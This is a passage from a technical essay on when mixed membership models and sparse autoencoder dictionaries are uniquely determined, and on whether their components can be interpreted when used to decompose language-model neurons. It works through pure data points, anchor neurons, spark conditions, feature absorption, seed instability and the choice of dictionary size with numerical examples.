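| 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.65 |

All three versions put the texts in the same order, but the last text is purely about dogs in only some of them. Adding neurons doesn't help if they all depend on the same two memberships, because the researcher can move every neuron's means in the same proportion.

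*Flexible Regularized Estimation in High-Dimensional Mixed Membership Models* gives an example in which the first component's membership shrinks to a third and its mean changes from μ₁ to 3μ₁ − 2μ₂. For the usual neuron, whose means are 4 and 6, the French mean becomes 3 × 4 − 2 × 6 = 0. A text that was 60% French is now 20% French, but its expected activation is still 4.8. The paper's model also lets each component vary around its mean. Rescaling that variation in the same way leaves the whole distribution of every observation unchanged, not only its mean.

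In the partial membership model with equal variances, the full distribution doesn't help, because a text's activations form one bell curve around 4.8 under both descriptions. It can help in the mixed membership model, where activations gather near the component means, so peaks at 4 and 6 would rule out a French mean of 0.

Assuming a particular distribution of memberships can also remove the ambiguity. Dharmawan and Chin point out that a rescaled Beta distribution is no longer a Beta distribution, although this gives only weak evidence for distinguishing the two descriptions.

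### Pure data points

The standard remedy is to assume that each component has at least one pure data point. If one text is purely French and another is purely about dogs, their expected activations are the component means. Means of 2 and 8 are then ruled out if any text has an expected activation of 0. Means of −5 and 15 are also ruled out, because no text has either expected activation.

This only works if every candidate model must obey the rule. Otherwise, someone could fit pure texts at 0 and 10 with means of −5 and 15 and call them all mixed. Chen and Gu's formal definition does not include this restriction, but their uniqueness theorem requires it because, for yes-or-no answers, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 can reproduce the averages of pure respondents whose probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The averages alone therefore cannot show whether pure data points exist. Showing that requires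 outside knowledge, such as knowing that a certain text is in French and has nothing to do with dogs.

Given a pure data point for every component, Chen and Gu prove that either of two conditions on the profiles is enough:

- The K profiles are linearly independent, so that Θ has rank K.
- Θ has rank K − 1, and no profile is an affine combination of the others, meaning a weighted sum whose weights add up to one but may be negative.

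If neither holds, a single data point with some membership in every component makes the model unidentifiable. Chen and Gu illustrate this with three profiles on four questions. In the first two, the probabilities of answering yes are (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2). Memberships are uniquely determined if the third profile is 0.8 on every question, but not if it is 0.5 on every question, because that is the average of the first two. Someone with a 0.5 probability of answering yes to each question could then belong wholly to the third profile or half to each of the others.

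Chen and Gu also prove that pure data points are nearly necessary. If all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and even one component lacks a pure data point, the model is not identifiable, because one can move that component's profile slightly further out and lower the memberships to compensate, as in the table. The exception is a profile already at a limit, such as a probability of 0, where it may be impossible to move it further out. *Covariate-assisted Grade of Membership Models via Shared Latent Geometry* (Xu and Gu, 2026) extends the result to models that use additional information about each data point.

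Pure data points also make the model easy to fit, because they are the corners of the cloud of data. For example, two neurons might have means of (4, 7) on French text and (6, 2) on text about dogs, with a mixed text at (5, 4.5). Chen and Gu's algorithm first picks the longest vector, (4, 7), and then removes the part of every vector that lies along it. The remainder of (6, 2) is longer than that of the mixed text, 4.2 compared with 2.1, so (6, 2) is the other corner. The mixed text is halfway between the two corners, so its memberships are one half each. With real data, the algorithm works on a compressed version of the table instead of the raw values.

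Noise can create false corners, so Chen and Gu first discard extreme points that have few close neighbours. This suits a survey in which each profile has many typical members, but if pure texts are rare, it could discard the ones the method depends on.

For models with two components, *Flexible Regularized Estimation in High-Dimensional Mixed Membership Models* rescales the memberships after fitting so that at least one observation belongs wholly to each component. The most extreme text for a component is then treated as belonging wholly to it, whatever its true membership, and adding a more extreme text would change the other texts' membership percentages. The paper calls the assumption that such observations exist relatively minor for two components but fairly strong for three or more.

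### When mixed data points are enough

Pure data points have a long history in imaging, where each pixel of a satellite picture may cover several materials. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) describes the "pure-pixel assumption" that every material completely fills at least one pixel. It treats this as the strictest in a range of conditions on how widely the data points must spread. Under the weaker conditions, one looks for the components that enclose the data in the smallest volume.

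For example, suppose three components are the corners of a triangle, and six texts cover every possible 80:20 mix of two of them. No text is pure, but the smallest triangle that encloses the six points is still the true one. If the mixes are 60:40 instead, a smaller, upside-down triangle encloses the points, so the method would return the wrong components. This happens whenever the ratio is below two to one.

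With only two components, however, the smallest interval containing the data ends at the most extreme texts, so the estimated components are correct only if those texts are pure, meaning that each belongs entirely to one component.

### Anchor words and neurons with one meaning

Topic models have a similar condition that applies to attributes instead of data points. An anchor word occurs with reasonable probability in one topic and almost never in the others. *Learning Topic Models* (2012) gives "soccer" as a possible anchor for sports. Most documents about sports may not contain "soccer", but one that does is very likely to be partly about sports. *Generalized Grade-of-Membership Estimation for High-dimensional Locally Dependent Data* draws the parallel between anchor words, pure respondents in surveys and pure nodes in networks.

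If texts are the data points and neurons the attributes, the counterpart of an anchor word is a neuron that responds to only one component. Suppose neuron A outputs 4 on purely French text and 0 on text purely about dogs, while neuron B outputs 0 and 6. A text that is 30% French has expected activations of (1.2, 4.2), and one that is 80% French has (3.2, 1.2). The straight line through these two points meets the axes at (4, 0) and (0, 6), which are the component means, so a researcher can find them without any pure texts.

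The anchors can then split a polysemantic neuron. If a third neuron averages 5.4 on the first text and 4.4 on the second, its French level f and dog level d must satisfy

0.3f + 0.7d = 5.4  and  0.8f + 0.2d = 4.4

The only solution is f = 4 and d = 6. So a few neurons with one meaning could help decompose the others. The French neurons in Pythia come close to having one meaning.

A layer probably doesn't have an anchor for every component. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (2015) reports that anchor words are inevitable with relatively few topics and a very large vocabulary. In superposition, by contrast, a layer has more features than neurons, and m neurons can anchor at most m components. *Learning Topic Models* (2021) warns that even ordinary documents can easily violate the anchor condition.

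In *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016) replace the anchor requirement with a milder condition and recover topics from how often pairs of words occur together. They note that earlier alternatives to anchors assumed that topics were uncorrelated and used statistics of three or more words at a time, which are hard to estimate reliably.

### Attributes that share a draw

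Pairs of attributes can distinguish memberships that give the same averages, but only if the attributes share a hidden draw of the profile. The person in the earlier example says yes to every question half of the time. If a profile is drawn separately for each question, the chance that this person says yes to both of the first two questions is 0.25, whether they belong wholly to the third profile or half to each of the others.

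If both questions use the same draw, half membership in each of the other profiles gives a joint probability of (0.2² + 0.8²)/2, or 0.34, while full membership in the third still gives 0.25. The two explanations therefore predict different joint probabilities, even though each question on its own still averages 0.5.

The dimension-grouped models described earlier make one draw per group of attributes. For these models, Gu and colleagues prove that the full distribution of the data determines the component distributions and how often each combination of draws occurs. It also determines which attributes belong to which group, as long as each attribute's distribution differs between at least two components.

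The first theorem requires each group to contain at least three attributes whose component distributions are linearly independent. An attribute with fewer answer categories than there are components can't meet this requirement, so yes-or-no questions don't qualify when there are three components. A later theorem combines attributes by dividing each group into three sets. The numbers of categories in each set must multiply to at least K, the number of components. Two yes-or-no questions have four joint answers, enough for three components, so six questions per group, two in each set, suffice. This version allows exceptions, but only for a negligible part of the possible parameter values.

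None of these theorems assumes pure data points, but they concern the population, not the individual text. A layer of 1,000 neurons in ten groups provides only ten draws per text, so a text's membership stays as uncertain as in the example where seven of ten attributes were at their dog level. A separate draw for each neuron would give 1,000 draws and a much better estimate of the membership, but it would remove the shared draws that help identify the components.

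### More components than a layer has room for

Chen and Gu's rank conditions limit the number of components. Together, they require the profiles to be affinely independent, meaning that none is an affine combination of the others. A line can contain at most two such points, a plane three, and an m-dimensional space m + 1. In a layer of m neurons, at most m + 1 components can therefore have unique convex weights at every point. This application to a layer is an inference, because neither Chen and Gu nor Qing discusses neural networks, and Qing assumes that there are no more components than dimensions.

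A square shows what goes wrong beyond the ceiling. One neuron outputs 4 on French text and 0 on English text. Another outputs 4 on text about dogs and 0 on text about trains. The four kinds of pure text sit at the corners of a square:

| Component | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---:|---:|
| English, about trains | 0 | 0 |
| French, about trains | 4 | 0 |
| English, about dogs | 0 | 4 |
| French, about dogs | 4 | 4 |

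The centre of the square, (2, 2), is halfway between French texts about trains and English texts about dogs, and also halfway between French texts about dogs and English texts about trains. Both descriptions give valid memberships, as does any weighted average of the two. Every other point inside the square also has more than one valid set of memberships, while points on its sides have only one.

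The ambiguity exists even if the researcher knows all four corners exactly. It does not require superposition, since it can arise with two features in two neurons if the model has a component for each combination of features. Every description of the centre makes the text half French and half about dogs, and the descriptions differ only in how they pair language with subject. Splitting the components into a language group and a subject group, as in the previous section, would remove the ambiguity. In general, using G groups raises the ceiling on the number of components from m + 1 to m + G.

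Superposition makes the gap much larger. A membership model of Bricken and colleagues' 512-neuron layer can have at most 513 components if every point it represents is to have unique weights, while their largest dictionary has 131,072 directions.

The ceiling applies to memberships inferred from average activations, in a model that takes weighted averages of the component means and allows any combination of components. The components themselves can still be found, since pure texts at the four corners of the square would reveal all four. The ceiling also does not affect hard membership, where every text sits at a corner.

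Sparsity can remove this ambiguity. If each text may belong to at most two components, the point (1, 1) must be 25% French about dogs and 75% English about trains, because every other description needs at least three. Only the centre is still ambiguous, and moving one corner slightly out of the plane would resolve that too, because the two diagonals would no longer cross. *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Nadisic, Vandaele and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to separate materials in images with fewer colour bands than materials. It proves that its method finds the true sources under mild assumptions if there is no noise. But the sparse problem is NP-complete, while the version without sparsity can be solved quickly.

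The full distribution can also distinguish the two descriptions if both neurons share one draw. A text that is half French about trains and half English about dogs then produces (4, 0) or (0, 4), whereas the rival description predicts (4, 4) or (0, 0). With separate draws, both descriptions predict all four pairs equally often. With a single blended distribution and equal variances, both predict a cloud around (2, 2).

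Suppose 60 neurons, each either on or off, form two groups of 30. Each group divides into three sets of ten, and each set has 1,024 joint states. By Gu and colleagues' theorem, the distribution can then identify up to 1,024 components, whereas average activations determine memberships uniquely for at most 61. With only two draws per text, though, estimates of an individual text's memberships would be very uncertain.

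*When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* (2013) reaches a similar result for models with more topics than vocabulary words. These models are not identifiable in general, but they almost always are if a topic persists over several words in a row. Texts tend to stay on a subject for a while, so this assumption could suit a model that treats a text's tokens as repeated measurements, although neighbouring activations also depend on each other in ways the assumption doesn't cover.

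Another option is to add measurements. Xu and Gu combine answers with covariates (other facts about the same people) and assume that both depend on the same memberships. Profiles that are affinely dependent in the answers alone may become affinely independent once the covariates are included. They tested this on 620 American students, using 26 mathematics questions and eight covariates. Memberships were clearly related to students' ratings of their own ability when the model used the covariates, but showed no visible pattern when it did not. Some of that agreement arose because the ratings were themselves among the covariates.

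For a network, the covariates could be labels for a text's language and subject. Activations from a later layer would be less useful, because if two texts have the same activation vector, anything the network computes from that vector alone is the same for both.

### Does any input activate only one feature?

Chen and Gu call the existence of pure data points a mild assumption for surveys, which seems reasonable given their example. The original grade of membership study had four medical profiles, including "asymptomatic" and "moderate", and a large sample of patients probably contains a typical case of each.

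The assumption is harder to defend for the features of a language model. A text about dogs has to be in some language. If the components are French and dogs, an English text about dogs can serve as the pure example of dogs. Once English is also a component, that text is mixed, and so is its translation into any other language that has its own component. Adding more components therefore tends to leave fewer pure texts.

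Pure tokens, which activate exactly one feature, become much rarer as the average number of active features rises. For a rough estimate, suppose 100,000 equally common features occur independently. If an average token activates ten of them, about one token in 2,200 is pure. A collection of eight billion tokens, the number Bricken and colleagues used, would then contain about 36 pure tokens for each feature. If the average is 20, the collection would contain only about 330 pure tokens in total, so nearly all features would have none. Real features are not independent, and some, such as those for language, are almost always present, which makes pure tokens even rarer.

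Nearly pure texts may be good enough when there are few components. If the purest French text is 95% French and the purest text about dogs is 95% about dogs, treating them as pure changes no text's membership by more than five percentage points. If they are 80% pure, a text that is 80% French will count as wholly French. A researcher can also write nearly pure texts, such as lists of French function words, which have hardly any subject matter, but this requires knowing the features in advance.

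If features add, even having many pure texts would not help. A French text about dogs would lie further out than a French text about trains or an English text about dogs, as it does in the square. An algorithm that looks for corners would therefore make it a component of its own, and would return combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Ten independent features that are each either absent or at full strength produce 1,024 such corners, but in ten dimensions memberships can be unique for at most 11 components.

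## When a sparse dictionary is uniquely determined

A sparse dictionary needs only ten directions for those ten features, because it adds features together instead of averaging combinations of them. If the dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, many lists of coefficients fit the same activations, and sparsity has to narrow them to one. Even then, several dictionaries may fit the data equally well, or training may find a wrong one.

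### Coefficients for a known dictionary

Suppose that a researcher already has the right dictionary, D, and wants to know which features are active in one activation vector. In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad gave a condition that depends on the dictionary's spark. The spark is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set in which some weighted sum is zero although the weights are not all zero. If a vector has a code (a list of coefficients) with s nonzero entries, and

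2s < spark(D)

then no other code with s or fewer nonzero entries produces that vector.

If two such codes gave the same vector, the dictionary would map their difference to zero. The difference has at most 2s nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2s directions would be linearly dependent, which the spark rules out.

Three unit vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, but any two are independent, so the spark is 3 and the condition holds only for s = 1. When one feature is on, no other code with a single nonzero entry produces the same vector. When two features are on, the code is not unique, because subtracting the same number from all three coefficients leaves the vector unchanged. For example, the two-feature codes (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) all produce the same vector.

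An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, which leaves only (2, 1, 0). But this constraint doesn't always make the sparsest code unique. If the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the spark is again 3, but the activation vector (1, 1) has two non-negative codes with two nonzero entries, (1, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0, 1.25).

In a layer of m neurons, any m + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most m + 1. Randomly placed directions almost always reach that maximum. For a 512-neuron layer, codes with up to 256 active directions would then be unique, far more than most SAEs use. But this guarantee assumes the activation vector is known exactly. If some directions are nearly dependent, very different codes can reproduce the vector almost equally well, and a little noise makes them impossible to tell apart.

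Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also impractical. A cheaper guarantee uses μ, the largest cosine similarity between any two directions, ignoring signs. Codes are unique if

s < (1 + 1/μ)/2

As Shi and colleagues point out, guarantees of this kind hold only up to around √m active directions when directions greatly outnumber neurons. With 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, μ is at least 0.044, so the guarantee covers at most 11 active directions. If even one pair of directions has a similarity of 0.7, the guarantee covers only one active direction.

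### A dictionary for known activations

Usually the dictionary is unknown too. In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved that noiseless data determine it, apart from the order and scale of its directions, under three assumptions:

- Every activation vector uses exactly k directions, and 2k is smaller than the spark.
- For every possible set of k directions, at least k + 1 vectors use that set.
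- The coefficients contain no coincidences. Any k + 1 vectors that use the same set span k dimensions, and any other k + 1 vectors span k + 1.

With k = 2, for example, the activations of French texts about dogs lie in one plane, and those of French texts about trains lie in another. Three activation vectors are linearly dependent exactly when they lie in the same plane, so a researcher can find the planes by checking triples for dependence. The two planes meet in a line, which is the French direction.

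The second assumption requires an enormous amount of data. The largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has 131,072 directions, so the assumption requires about 26 billion activation vectors if k is 2 and more than 10⁴⁵ if k is 10, while they had eight billion. A smaller collection may still determine the dictionary uniquely, since the assumption is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

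Real features also don't occur in every combination. For example, every text about Border Collies is also about dogs. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions, d₁ for dogs and d₂ for Border Collies, and always have a strength of 1. The data then contain d₁ and d₁ + d₂, but never d₂ alone. A dictionary with one direction along d₁ and another along d₁ + d₂ reproduces every text with one active latent, while the true dictionary needs two for texts about Border Collies. If the dictionary directions have length one, the L1 penalty on the Border Collie texts also falls, from 2λ to 1.41λ.

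Sparsity therefore favours the wrong dictionary, in which the dog latent does not activate on texts about Border Collies. Researchers call this feature absorption. Shi and colleagues describe a similar construction by Chanin and colleagues and stress that it involves no superposition, because the two directions are perpendicular.

Chen and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem that needs far less data and allows more features than dimensions. It doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance. The main assumptions are:

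- The number of active features per input stays below a fixed limit.
- When a feature is present, its average strength is not negligible.
- Different features have nearly perpendicular directions.
- Features rarely occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other particular feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

The theorem also assumes that the squared coefficients sum to one on every input, somewhat as a membership model fixes the sum of its weights. Rescaling each activation vector to a standard length roughly satisfies this assumption when the directions are nearly perpendicular.

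Under these assumptions, there is a smallest dictionary that fits the data. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions has nearly the same directions, or splits some of them into several latents that add up to the original direction. The match becomes exact only as the number of features approaches infinity.

The limit on co-occurrence is the least plausible condition for a language model. With 100,000 features, 1/√n is about 0.3%. In a mostly English collection, most texts about dogs contain the English feature, so the dog and English features exceed the limit several hundredfold. Every text about Border Collies is also about dogs, so that pair violates the limit as much as possible. Simulations suggest that the limit matters in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained an SAE on 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, the share of features it recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence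 approached 1/√n, which was about 6% in this case.

### Low error with the wrong directions

Even if only one dictionary meets such conditions, SAE training is not a direct search for it, and a wrong dictionary can have zero reconstruction error. For example, with two neurons, four latents that point in the positive and negative directions of each neuron's axis can reproduce every activation vector exactly using ReLU coefficients, whatever the features' true directions are.

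Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for SAEs and related methods in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a retitled version of their earlier paper. They assume that features combine by addition and are so rare that inputs containing two or more of them have little effect on the reconstruction error. This error is then zero if and only if the SAE correctly reconstructs each feature when it occurs alone. When latents outnumber features, many solutions meet this condition. In an example with four features, a trained model had almost no error even though none of its directions matched a feature.

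Features must be very rare for the analysis to hold. What the analysis leaves out is at most r²C, where r is the average number of active features per input and C is the largest possible reconstruction error. This bound is 1% of C when r = 0.1, but it equals C when r = 1 and is then uninformative.

Training can also stall before it reaches a low error. In another example from the paper, two features lie along the axes of two neurons. One latent responds equally to both and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while a second latent is dead. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error. Turning the live latent towards one feature doesn't help, because the gain on that feature equals the loss on the other. The error falls only if the dead latent becomes active again. Tang and colleagues prove that such solutions exist for many ways of grouping features into shared latents.

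This helps explain why researchers restart dead latents during training. In an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting them lowered the final loss. But an SAE can reach a low loss with wrong directions, so this result alone does not show that restarting improves recovery.

Tang and colleagues' own remedy is feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. They tested it on 1,000 artificial features in 768 dimensions, with 16,000 latents and about ten active features per input. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's encoder weights was above 0.95. Among features without an anchor, recovery rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for a TopK SAE and from 84.8% to 89.4% for a BatchTopK SAE.

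The high starting points are more interesting than the gains because ten active features per input is far outside the range the theory covers. The test was easier in another respect, since it had only 1.3 features per dimension. An ordinary ReLU SAE recovered none of the features, and its average best match was 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. Part of that failure may come from measuring the encoder weights, which may differ from the decoder's directions.

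### Shrinking and vanishing features

An SAE can have the right directions and still compute the wrong coefficients. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE that uses each feature's true direction for both encoding and decoding. This SAE has no bias terms and no L1 penalty, which would itself shrink the coefficients, but interference between features still shrinks them.

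The first two rows below are their examples. The third keeps the same directions as the second but leaves out the weakest feature.

| Directions of the three features | True strengths | Sparsest non-negative code | SAE coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third opposite, first perpendicular | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) |
| 120 degrees apart | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) | (0.3, 0, 0) |
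| 120 degrees apart | (0.7, 0.5, 0) | (0.7, 0.5, 0) | (0.45, 0.15, 0) |

In the first row, the second feature, which is the strongest, shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2 and appears weaker than the first, while the third vanishes. The layer stores only the difference between the second and third features, so no method could recover both from this one vector.

In the third row, the layer retains enough information to recover the features, because only one non-negative code with at most two nonzero entries fits. A search for the sparsest code would find it, but the SAE does not because its encoder makes a single pass. No choice of encoder weights would solve the problem for every pair of features. To measure d₁ correctly alongside either d₂ or d₃, the weights would need an inner product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with both d₂ and d₃, which is impossible because d₁ = −(d₂ + d₃).

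Cui and colleagues also present a theorem that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error when features share dimensions as opposite pairs or polygons. This cannot hold in general for a ReLU encoder, because four latents along the axes and their opposites reproduce the 120-degree example without error, while the true directions do not.

Cui and colleagues' positive result concerns the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never has more than one active feature. In that limit, the true directions recover the features perfectly if no two directions have a positive inner product. But at most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet that condition, which allows only 1,024 features in a layer of 512 neurons. They also state that the solution is unique when there are as many latents as features. This is false at the maximum of 2m directions, because rotating all the axes together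 gives another solution with no error.

For less sparse features, they propose giving each neuron its own weight in the reconstruction error, with smaller weights for more polysemantic neurons. They use the variance of a neuron's activations as a rough guide, taking higher variance as a sign of fewer meanings. In simulations with 200 features and 20 neurons, this weighting brought the coefficients closer to the true strengths when features were not very sparse. In Pythia-160M, a similar weighting raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers, though that score does not measure whether the latents match the network's features. No weighting can recover information that the layer did not store, as in the first row of the table.

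### A training method with a guarantee

Chen and colleagues report a more positive result for a method called bias adaptation, which adjusts the constant in each latent's encoder so that the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs. The method lowers the constant if the latent is active too often and raises it if the latent is hardly ever active. The full version sorts latents into groups with different target frequencies, because some features are more common than others.

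The proof covers a simplified version in which the feature directions are random and all latents share one target frequency. The constant also stays fixed, because with random directions a fixed constant produces roughly the right frequency, and the SAE's output is so small that each latent learns independently of the others. Under further conditions on how often features occur, every feature ends up with at least one latent whose direction is very close to the feature's own.

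Training latents independently makes the proof manageable but wastes some of them, because several can learn the same feature. In a normal SAE, once one latent has accounted for a feature, little of it remains in the reconstruction error for others to learn. Simulations with a normal output scale recovered all the features with far fewer latents than the theorem requires. The full method also gave more consistent latents than TopK on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose true features are unknown.

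### How many latents recur

Researchers can test consistency without knowing the true features. If the data and the training method determined a dictionary, training twice from different random starting weights should give the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on a layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared, even though this threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees between paired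 vectors.

When nine SAEs were trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less across seeds, as did those with more active latents per token. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. Longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

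Small dictionaries can agree much better. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Leask and colleagues of two GPT-2 dictionaries with 3,072 latents each. For 94% of the latents in one dictionary, the other contained a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7.

A larger study found that most latents recur across SAEs either nearly always or only sometimes, while a smaller group almost never recurs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents match the same one.

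They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance reconstructed | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
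| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

About 8% of the latents in the main TopK set-up were still unstable even after training on ten billion tokens. Most of the stability disappeared in a GPT-2 with random weights, so the stable latents probably reflect something the network learned.

The L1 result is not proof of better recovery, because an objective that favours the wrong dictionary can produce the same one every time, as in the Border Collie example. Runs can also agree because they share a starting point, which seemed possible for archetypal SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained archetypal SAEs from independent starting points and found no advantage in stability.

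The unstable latents also have some structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that those from different runs lay in much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differed. The effective dimension of that subspace was about 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for the stable latents. A subspace that large constrains the latents only loosely, but a simulation supports the idea that SAEs can recover a subspace without recovering the directions inside it. Of 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 80 had ordinary directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 recurred almost every time, while those for the 20 recurred about a quarter of the time.

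Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with three features in the same plane has a spark of at most 3. The spark condition then does not guarantee a unique code when two features are active.

For a polysemantic neuron, this means some of its parts may depend on the seed. Suppose two latents lie in such a plane and contribute 4 and 6 to the neuron's activation. Another run could learn different directions in the same plane, with contributions of 1 and 9. The plane contributes 10 in both runs, but a researcher who trained only one SAE would have no reason to doubt the split.

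### Which assumptions a researcher can check

Memberships are unique if there are few components and each has a pure data point, meaning one that belongs only to that component. Dictionary theorems allow many more components than neurons, and some allow several active features on every input. However, they assume sparse coefficients and distinct directions, and often that features seldom occur together. The results for extreme sparsity are similar to the membership theorems, because an input with only one active feature is effectively a pure data point.

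| Assumption | Needed for | Test on a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No more than m + 1 components | Memberships from averages | Count the components and neurons |
| A pure data point for each component | Memberships | Write or select texts, for known features only |
| Few active features per input | Dictionaries | No direct test |
| Distinct directions | Dictionaries | Compare estimated directions, for known features only |
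| Rare co-occurrence | Chen and colleagues' theorem | Count labelled texts, for known features only |

The assumption about co-occurrence is the easiest dictionary assumption to test, and it clearly fails for features such as language and subject. To test whether features have distinct directions, a researcher could subtract the average activations of English texts from those of their French translations, do the same for other pairs, and measure how similar the resulting directions are. Similar directions would suggest that the assumption of distinct directions may fail, but dissimilar ones would not show that it holds for features the researcher had not thought of.

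Sparsity is harder to test, because in a TopK SAE the researcher's choice of k limits the number of active latents, however many features the network uses. Researchers could instead add artificial features with known directions and frequencies to recorded activations and see how many an SAE recovers. If it missed most of them, there would be little reason to trust it to recover the network's own features. Success would show only that training can recover features as sparse and distinct as the artificial ones.

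## Whether the components can be interpreted

Suppose a model represents a text as 60% component 1 and 40% component 3, and a neuron's average activation is 4 on component 1 and 6 on component 3. If component 1 is French and component 3 is dogs, this explains why the neuron outputs about 4.8. If component 3 is only a list of average activations that nobody has matched to any property of text, "40% component 3" restates the neuron's output in different units. A uniqueness theorem would not help, because it can guarantee that no other component fits as well but does not show how to describe the one that does.

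### More profiles than anyone can read

Statisticians who fit mixed membership models to epidemiological data face a conflict between fit and interpretability. Standard methods almost always favour more than six profiles, but nobody can then say what it means for a person to belong partly to four or more of them. Seven profiles give 35 combinations of four, and each would need its own explanation. Most researchers name the profiles and give little attention to shared membership, which in effect reduces the model to hard clustering.

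One remedy is to divide the survey questions by subject, fit a small model to each set, and study how people's memberships in the models correlate. This works when researchers know the subject of each question. It is harder to apply to a layer, because a neuron that responds to both French and dogs belongs in two sets.

### Playing styles that no player could have

Gruhl and Erosheva's basketball model has only five components, and they were easy to name. Some of the estimated means are nevertheless impossible:

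| Component | Minutes per game (at most 48) | Share of baskets assisted |
|---|---:|---:|
| High minute shooters | 42.4 | 132% |
| 3-point specialists | 13.4 | 108% |
| Active players | 416.0 | −179% |
| Limited big men | 18.1 | 71% |
| Ball handlers | 29.4 | −12% |

The components' names are based on the order of their means rather than the values. The "active players" component ranks above the others on almost every statistic except mid- and long-range shooting, but its mean playing time is 416 minutes per game, which is impossible in a 48-minute game. The model still fits because no player comes close to belonging wholly to the most extreme components.

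The shares are also hard to read as proportions, because each component's influence depends on its precision as well as its share. Suppose the active-player component had one hundredth of the precision of the limited-big-man component. A player with 20% membership in active players and 80% in limited big men would average about 19 minutes, only one more than a pure limited big man. With equal precisions, the same player would average about 98 minutes.

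The model is still informative about players whose styles are well known. Chris Paul, whom most observers consider a pure point guard, had 80% of his membership in ball handlers. Three "combo guards", who mix the work of two guard positions, were split mostly between ball handlers and 3-point specialists. An earlier analysis that assigned each player to a single cluster needed a separate cluster for combo guards, one of 13. People who follow basketball can check whether these descriptions are sensible. An odd component would be harder to spot in a typical neuron, because nobody knows neurons as well as fans know these players.

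### Choosing the number of components

Gruhl and Erosheva fitted models with four, five and six components. They simulated data from each model and checked whether the distributions of the statistics and the rank correlations between them resembled those of the real players. They chose five components because it was the smallest number that fitted well enough. They also noted that the five components were easy to interpret and that each had at least one player with a membership above 20%.

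This procedure balances fit against readability, but every percentage depends on how many components are chosen. A share reported as "40% dogs" with one set of components may become "25% dogs and 15% pets" with a larger set.

The number of latents in a dictionary is no easier to choose. The training loss is a poor guide because it can be lower for a dictionary with far too many latents. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for every sparsity penalty up to a fairly high level.

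Different measures of quality also favour different dictionary sizes. On the benchmark SAEBench, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and description scores for every type of SAE. For all types except one, it also produced more latents that failed to activate on inputs containing their concept. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE's 2,304 latents, used about four at a time, explained 55% of the variance among those directions. One feature in a large dictionary may thus be a combination of several features in a smaller one. Shi and colleagues conclude that no study has established a uniquely correct size.

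### Latents compared with neurons

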